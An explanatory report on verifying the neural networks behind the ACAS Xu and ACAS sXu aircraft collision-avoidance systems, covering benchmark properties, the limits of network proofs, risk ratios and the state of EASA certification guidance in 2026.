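Katz and colleagues wrote the ten properties to test a solver, and a network could satisfy all of them while handling crossing traffic badly. An avionics developer would instead start from a system specification, as Damour and colleagues did when they required agreement with the standardized table. The proposal for a 2026 benchmark called cersyve criticizes ACAS Xu and other benchmarks for checking only part of the state space, whereas a safety certificate for a controller has to hold everywhere in it. The cersyve networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters, but nnenum, which solved 98% of ACAS Xu, solved only 3 of the 12 cersyve instances.

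The ACAS Xu properties have a physical meaning, which is an advantage over most image benchmarks, but researchers don't always preserve that meaning. Brix and colleagues illustrate ACAS Xu with a requirement, not among the benchmark's ten properties, that neither strong turn should be the worst option when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Their formula requires that neither strong turn have the lowest score, but in the released networks the lowest score is the best. A verifier would process this formula as readily as the correct one, even though it would forbid strong turns exactly when the ownship is most likely to need one.

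### Why the set stayed in the competition

At least half of the teams voted for ACAS Xu in 2026, probably in part because it was convenient. Ladner and colleagues do not record the teams' reasons, but ACAS Xu was one of only three of the 24 main-track benchmarks with results for all 13 tools, and a team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool can't read. Brix and colleagues also recommend that new teams start with networks of this general type.

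ACAS Xu is worth keeping as a benchmark partly because many neural controllers are as small as its networks. Huang's *2020 Benchmark Proposal* offers a set of controllers with two to four inputs and three or four hidden layers. In the 2026 competition's overview, seven of the 25 benchmark sets have no more than six inputs.

The small size also makes exact answers possible. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) states that verification benchmarks generally lack known correct answers, so nobody can score a verifier exactly. For ACAS Xu, anyone can check each of the 47 violations by running the network on its counterexample. The evidence for the other 139 answers is that several complete verifiers agree, which is weaker than a checked proof but enough to make a wrong answer noticeable.

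Small benchmarks remain useful for testing verifiers that produce checkable proofs, because writing the proofs takes extra work. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the proofs that a special version of the verifier Marabou writes for another program to check. The study used every competition benchmark on which that version scaled reasonably well, including ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu can provide a realistic first test for methods that are too slow for image networks.

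Because the set is fixed, researchers can also compare a new verifier with Reluplex on the same networks and properties, as long as they allow for faster hardware and nine years of tuning. The networks can still supply hard problems. In the new "isomorphic" set based on ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, but PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38.

A good result on the 186 instances is therefore evidence that a verifier is correct and fast on small ReLU networks with few inputs, though the quadrotor and cersyve results show that this should not be assumed for every small controller. As CORA's scores show, it is not evidence that the verifier can handle large networks or ones that take camera images, so that claim requires testing on such networks directly.

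### A second table, for small aircraft

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, tried the same methods on ACAS sXu, a newer variant of ACAS Xu for small unmanned aircraft, which have even less room for a large table. Irfan and colleagues used an early prototype table with 121 million states to train 50 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and ten values of τ. Each network has 150 ReLU nodes, half as many as in an ACAS Xu prototype. Together they take up 792 kB and give the table's best advisory in 94.4% of states.

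Irfan and colleagues used the table as the specification instead of a list of properties. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes and used Marabou to check whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in the box. If it didn't, they split the box into smaller ones to measure how much of its volume got a different advisory. They sampled about 1% of the boxes for 45 networks and left out the five whose training data contain only COC advisories. The median network gave the table's advisory in 99.66% of the volume, and the worst in 67.03%. The boxes leave out the borders between advisories, where a network is most likely to differ from its table, so these figures are probably higher than the networks' overall accuracy.

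Irfan and colleagues then applied Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis to whole encounters, with the ownship flying at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to prove anything, but one with 34.6 million cells was fine enough. They ran the same analysis on the lookup table, a comparison that Bak and Tran did not make for ACAS Xu. The table below gives the smallest horizontal separation, in feet, that the analysis could guarantee. δ is the allowed error in each aircraft's turn rate, in degrees per second. In the "level" columns the aircraft start at the same altitude, and in the others they may start at different altitudes.

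| δ | Network | Table | Network, level | Table, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 | 541 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922 | 485 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 | 460 |

A value below 500 means that the proof failed, not that an NMAC can happen. The method proved the networks safe wherever it proved the table safe, so at least in these encounters, compression did not make the system harder to prove safe.

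The methods therefore also worked on the new networks, although this was not an independent test. Three of the paper's seven authors had co-written *Reluplex*, and the new networks imitate a table with the same structure as the original. The closed-loop proofs cover only one of the table's 72 speed combinations, in which the intruder is slower than the ownship. The table includes intruders at up to 1,200 feet per second but no ownship faster than 472. Many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found on the ACAS Xu prototypes involved a slow ownship and a very fast intruder, which is an ordinary encounter for a small drone near an airliner's path.

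## What separates a network proof from airspace safety and certification

A proof about a network is far from a proof that an aircraft is safe. Under Property 3, for example, COC never gets the best score when a fast, oncoming intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, and this holds for 42 of the 45 networks. To conclude from this that two aircraft will stay apart, an engineer must also make assumptions about the code that runs the network, the logic that uses its scores, the sensors, the ownship's response, the intruder and the surrounding traffic.

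### From the network file to the advisory

The proof applies to the numbers in a network file and assumes exact arithmetic, but an aircraft would run compiled code, which rounds every intermediate result. Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem. A safety margin can cover the difference between the proof and the code. If the compiled code reproduces each scaled score to within 0.0001, then at worst the COC score is too low by that amount and the best turn's score is too high by the same amount. Property 3 then holds for the code if, in exact arithmetic, COC always scores at least 0.0002 worse than the best turn, or about 0.075 points on the original scale. The standard query has no such margin, but adding one only changes a constant in each of the four output inequalities.

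The code also has to pick the right network. Property 3 holds on N₁,₆, for τ = 40, and fails on N₁,₇, for τ = 60. If τ is 55 seconds and the previous advisory was COC, a system that rounds τ down runs N₁,₆ and cannot output COC. A system that picks the nearest value runs N₁,₇ and might output COC. COC is probably harmless that long before the aircraft reach the same altitude, but no proof about a single network covers the code that chooses between them.

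Next, the system adjusts the scores. The online cost that Julian and colleagues describe makes COC and the weak turns less attractive after a strong turn, and the COC penalty makes COC less attractive after any turn. Neither adjustment can break property 3, because both make the system less likely to choose COC. But the online cost could break property 10, which requires COC after a strong left turn.

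The tracking filter causes more trouble. With possible states s₁, s₂ and so on, weighted b₁, b₂ and so on, each advisory's average score is

b₁ · Y(s₁) + b₂ · Y(s₂) + …

Suppose the filter can't determine whether the intruder is 0.05 radians to the left or right, and gives each state a weight of 0.5. The scores below are invented, and the lowest is best.

| Advisory | Intruder slightly left | Intruder slightly right | Average |
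|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Weak left | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Weak right | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Strong left | 60 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Strong right | 5 | 60 | 32.5 |

Property 3 holds in both states, since a turn beats COC in each. But COC has the best average, so the system flies straight on towards the intruder. COC's real score would probably be much worse this close to an oncoming aircraft, but property 3 doesn't require that. COC can win on average because property 3 allows a different turn to beat it at each point. A stronger property would require the same turn, such as strong right, to beat COC at every point in the region. That turn would then also beat COC in every weighted average of those points.

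Several intruders create a similar problem. If the system adds up the scores for all of them, a second aircraft on the right can penalize right turns so heavily that the system selects COC. If it uses only the scores for the most threatening intruder, property 3 still holds as long as that intruder is the one ahead. In Julian and colleagues' simulation with ten aircraft, a few aircraft reversed their turns as different intruders became more urgent.

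The evidence for the full logic comes mainly from simulations like these. Julian and Kochenderfer included one online cost in their VerticalCAS proof, but neither they nor Bak and Tran modelled the filter or a second intruder.

### Sensors, turns and the other aircraft

Property 3 applies to the state that the network receives, which may not be the true one. When the intruder is 1,650 feet away, a sideways error of 100 feet in its measured position changes its measured angle by 0.061 radians. The property covers only 0.06 radians on either side of straight ahead, so this error can move an intruder from directly ahead to outside the region in the sensor data.

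The heading range leaves even less room for error. It runs from 3.10 to π, and an exactly oncoming intruder is at its upper edge. A tiny error in one direction changes the network's input from 3.14 to −3.14, where property 3 no longer applies. A verifier could cover such errors by checking a larger region that includes headings near both π and −π. But checking the network doesn't help if the sensors never detect the intruder.

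The advisory also has to come early enough. In the region of property 3, it comes too late to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if the aircraft are already at the same altitude. Suppose each flies directly towards the other at 1,000 feet per second. A turn at 3 degrees per second takes about 4.4 seconds to move the ownship 500 feet sideways, and in that time the distance between them shrinks by about 8,800 feet. The ownship therefore has to start turning at least that far away, roughly five times the distance in property 3, and each second of delay adds another 2,000 feet to the distance needed.

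At 1,000 feet per second, a level turn of 3 degrees per second requires a bank angle of about 58 degrees and almost twice the normal lift, which not every aircraft can achieve. With a bank of 30 degrees, moving 500 feet sideways takes about 7.3 seconds, so the turn has to start nearly 15,000 feet away, even ignoring the time needed to roll into it. In Bak and Tran's analysis, the ownship can reach the full turn rate instantly at any speed, so their safety proof for fast ownships applies only to a limited extent to real aircraft.

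The intruder may carry the same system. Suppose two such aircraft meet head-on and sensor errors make each misjudge the other's position. The first places the second slightly to its left and turns right, while the second places the first slightly to its right and turns left. Because they face each other, both move to the same side and remain on a collision course. Both networks still satisfy property 3, which allows any turn.

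Coordination prevents this by having the aircraft agree on compatible manoeuvres. The advisories in the full standards carry coordination information, but HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS reduce the previous advisory to a single number, as Christensen and colleagues point out. Even coordinated advisories only work if both aircraft follow them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011), a European safety assessment of such systems, includes material on this accident. An unmanned aircraft can follow its own advisories automatically, but the other aircraft may still not follow its advisories.

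A property's importance also depends on the traffic. Christensen and colleagues report that the standards limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Both aircraft are within that limit in only about 3% of the speed combinations in property 3, so the property mostly describes encounters that the standardized system would never have to handle.

### The risk ratio

In practice, designers and regulators judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces the risk across many encounters. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

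risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system)

Both probabilities refer to the same set of encounters. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it cuts NMACs by 90%. Safety studies found that systems like TCAS reduce collision risk by a factor of three, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.33 for collisions rather than NMACs.

Midair collisions are so rare that nobody can reliably measure how much a collision avoidance system reduces them in service. Fowler and Thomas (2012), in *Safety Case for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, call such a measurement impractical and note that predictions of the reduction came from extensive simulation studies.

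The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet in a particular airspace. Developers usually build it from radar recordings. The model generates combinations of speeds, altitudes, courses, turns and climbs about as often as they occur in real traffic. A simulator then runs each encounter with and without the system.

Suppose 10,000 of 10 million encounters end in an NMAC without the system. With the system, 900 of these still do (unresolved NMACs), and 100 encounters that would have been safe now end in an NMAC (induced NMACs). The risk ratio is (900 + 100) / 10,000 = 0.1.

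Julian and colleagues do not report how many NMACs their 10 million simulated encounters would have produced without a collision avoidance system, so their results don't give a risk ratio. If the number were 10,000, as in the example, the ratios would be 0.147 for the updated table and 0.145 for the final networks.

A risk ratio doesn't give the risk per flight hour either, because that also depends on how often encounters happen. If an aircraft had one encounter like those in the simulations every 10,000 hours, the final networks' rate would mean one NMAC in about 70 million hours. In airspace with ten times as many encounters, it would mean one in about 7 million hours.

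### Passing one test and failing the other

A system with a risk ratio of 0.1 is very useful, but it can't be proved to prevent every NMAC. The same may be true of the prototype networks. Bak and Tran's overtaking encounter is an induced NMAC, but if real traffic rarely includes such a slow ownship and fast intruder, such failures hardly affect the risk ratio.

A network can also satisfy the properties and barely reduce collision risk. One that output strong right in the regions of properties 3 and 4 and COC everywhere else would satisfy both, but its risk ratio would be close to 1, because almost all dangerous encounters require a turn long before the aircraft reach those regions. A closed-loop proof would rule out this network, but it applies only to encounters that fit its assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS proof assumes the intruder turns at no more than 0.2 degrees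 per second. An encounter model would include much sharper turns, which the proof doesn't cover.

Some encounters end in an NMAC whatever the system does, for example when an intruder appears at very short range. A worst-case proof has to exclude these encounters, or every system would fail. The risk ratio can include them because it compares NMAC risk with and without the system, and they count in both cases.

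A network can also be easier to prove safe if it is overly cautious. Julian and Kochenderfer had to make their HorizontalCAS networks alert more often before they could prove them safe against even slightly unpredictable intruders. Simulation studies count alerts and reversals as well as near mid-air collisions (NMACs), so they would show the drawbacks of this change.

A developer therefore needs both simulation, which shows whether the system reduces overall risk in realistic traffic, and a proof or backward search, which can uncover failures too rare for random testing to find. It might be useful to prove that the system never induces an NMAC. The system would not have to resolve impossible encounters, but a verifier would have to compare two flights, one with the system and one without.

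### The table as a specification

To certify a system, authorities want evidence that engineers developed it in a disciplined way, as well as a low risk ratio. Engineers normally break the system's requirements down into requirements for each component and trace the code back to them. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Clavière, 2020) uses ACAS Xu to explain why this doesn't work for a neural network. The training examples specify the network's behaviour only at individual points, so engineers cannot translate a system requirement such as "avoid near mid-air collisions" into requirements for the network.

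Gabreau and colleagues avoid this problem by using the table itself as the requirement. They present their argument as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it. Christensen and colleagues' summary of it, together with the earlier work of Damour and colleagues, gives the following main steps:

1. Authorities have recognised the standardized table, so its advisories define correct behaviour.
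2. The table covers the whole operating range, so comparing the controller with all of it checks every functional requirement.
3. A verifier identifies every box where the network might disagree with the table, and the safety net takes over there.
4. The combined controller therefore agrees with its specification throughout the operating range.

Gabreau and colleagues link the evidence for each step to the objectives of a planned industry standard for machine learning. They warn that these links reflect their own interpretation of an unfinished draft, and that parts of the argument may have to change.

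Damour and colleagues' earlier assurance case has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the existing guidance for developing aircraft systems. It lists "defeaters", reasons why a conclusion might be wrong. One is that a network's inner workings are opaque, so agreement with the standardized data may not be enough. Damour and colleagues respond by comparing the hybrid controller's behaviour with the table's in simulations. They consider the ten properties of Katz and colleagues insufficient for certification, because nothing links those properties explicitly to the standard.

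The advantage of this approach is that existing evidence about the table carries over to the controller. If the controller always gives the table's advisories, simulations of the table also describe the controller's performance, including with noisy sensors and turning intruders. Property 3 needs no separate proof if the table never outputs COC in that region, because the controller won't either.

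But the agreement check compares only the best advisories, not the scores the filter averages. In the invented example above, raising the COC score from 25 to 40 in both states leaves the best advisory in each state unchanged but changes the result of the averaging from COC to a weak turn.

The controller also inherits any mistakes in the table, such as the unsafe advisories that Jeannin and colleagues found in the 2014 ACAS X tables. "Exhaustive" verification has so far been limited in scope, since Damour and colleagues checked only τ = 0 and one pair of speeds.

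### Safety nets and EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues relate their safety nets to guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. EASA's concept paper on machine learning adds steps to the usual development process for training a model and verifying the result. It sets objectives for each step. Three of these objectives are especially relevant here, and they also appear in a proposed new version.

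| Objective in Issue 2 | What it requires | Evidence from the safety net | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Limits on how much worse the model may do on inputs outside its training data | Every possible grid point has been checked | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | Comparison with every table entry | SU-LM-11 |
| IMP-11 | Verification of the implemented model against its requirements | Comparison with every table entry | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |

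LM-04 is difficult for most neural networks to meet because, as EASA acknowledges, the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose for large ones. Developers normally hold back some data to test a model on unfamiliar cases, but Christensen and colleagues train and test on the whole table. The system rounds each state to a grid point, so the network never receives an unfamiliar input.

The proposed version splits LM-04 in two. SU-LM-14 calls for evidence after the fact, which the complete comparison provides. S-LM-06 calls for a limit in advance, which Christensen and colleagues concede statistical theory still can't provide for large networks. They conclude that the change does not weaken their argument, but that seems too optimistic unless EASA accepts the later evidence in place of the limit.

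For IMP-11, a developer would have to repeat the comparison with the compiled code on the aircraft's own hardware. This looks feasible. Christensen and colleagues measured 46 microseconds per advisory on a workstation. At that speed, checking all 36.5 million grid points in VerticalCAS would take less than half an hour, and checking the estimated 1.2 billion states in one part of the full ACAS Xu would take about 15 hours. Avionics hardware would be slower, but developers could divide the work among many identical units.

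Christensen and colleagues add that even their worst network would remain certifiable, because the safety net corrects all its errors. That is true of its advisories at the grid points, but it means the argument depends little on the network. The safety net makes the network's known errors harmless without giving any reason to trust the network on its own.

The mapping also assumes easier conditions than ACAS Xu faces. It assumes that both aircraft fly in European Class C airspace, that every intruder broadcasts its position, and that a pilot decides whether each advisory is safe to follow. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and must also handle intruders that transmit nothing.

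The pilot's role matters because EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A system that advises a pilot would be Level 1. One that carries out avoidance turns on an unmanned aircraft would probably be Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely an operator supervises it.

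### Guidance and approval in 2026

The rules for certifying such a system are still incomplete.

| Document | Scope | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published in November 2025, with EASA's responses to comments pending in September 2026 |
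| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and other kinds of AI | Published for comment in June 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard for developing systems with machine learning | Draft, due on December 31, 2026 |

The public could comment on the first regulatory proposal until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA scheduled a ten-week consultation on Proposed Issue 03, which it describes as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

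The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324, the standard that Gabreau and colleagues were anticipating. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, now gives the end of December 2026. The group's planned report on use cases is due in mid-2027.

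The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions, but the edition will also apply only up to development assurance level C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory from ACAS X could be catastrophic. If the safety assessment for a particular aircraft put the collision avoidance function at level A or B, developers could not use the first edition for it.

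Assessors might assign a lower level because collision avoidance acts only after other safeguards have failed. A hybrid design could also support a lower level for the network, if they accepted the safety net as protection against the network's errors. However, the safety net takes over only in states where developers expect a disagreement, so in other states it would not catch an unexpected fault in the code that runs the network.

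No aviation authority appears to have approved a learned collision avoidance function, although the evidence is indirect. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work mentions no such approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US national transportation library, lists collision avoidance as a promising use of AI but describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications. Even the standard for the table-based ACAS Xu was still awaiting FAA action in June 2026.
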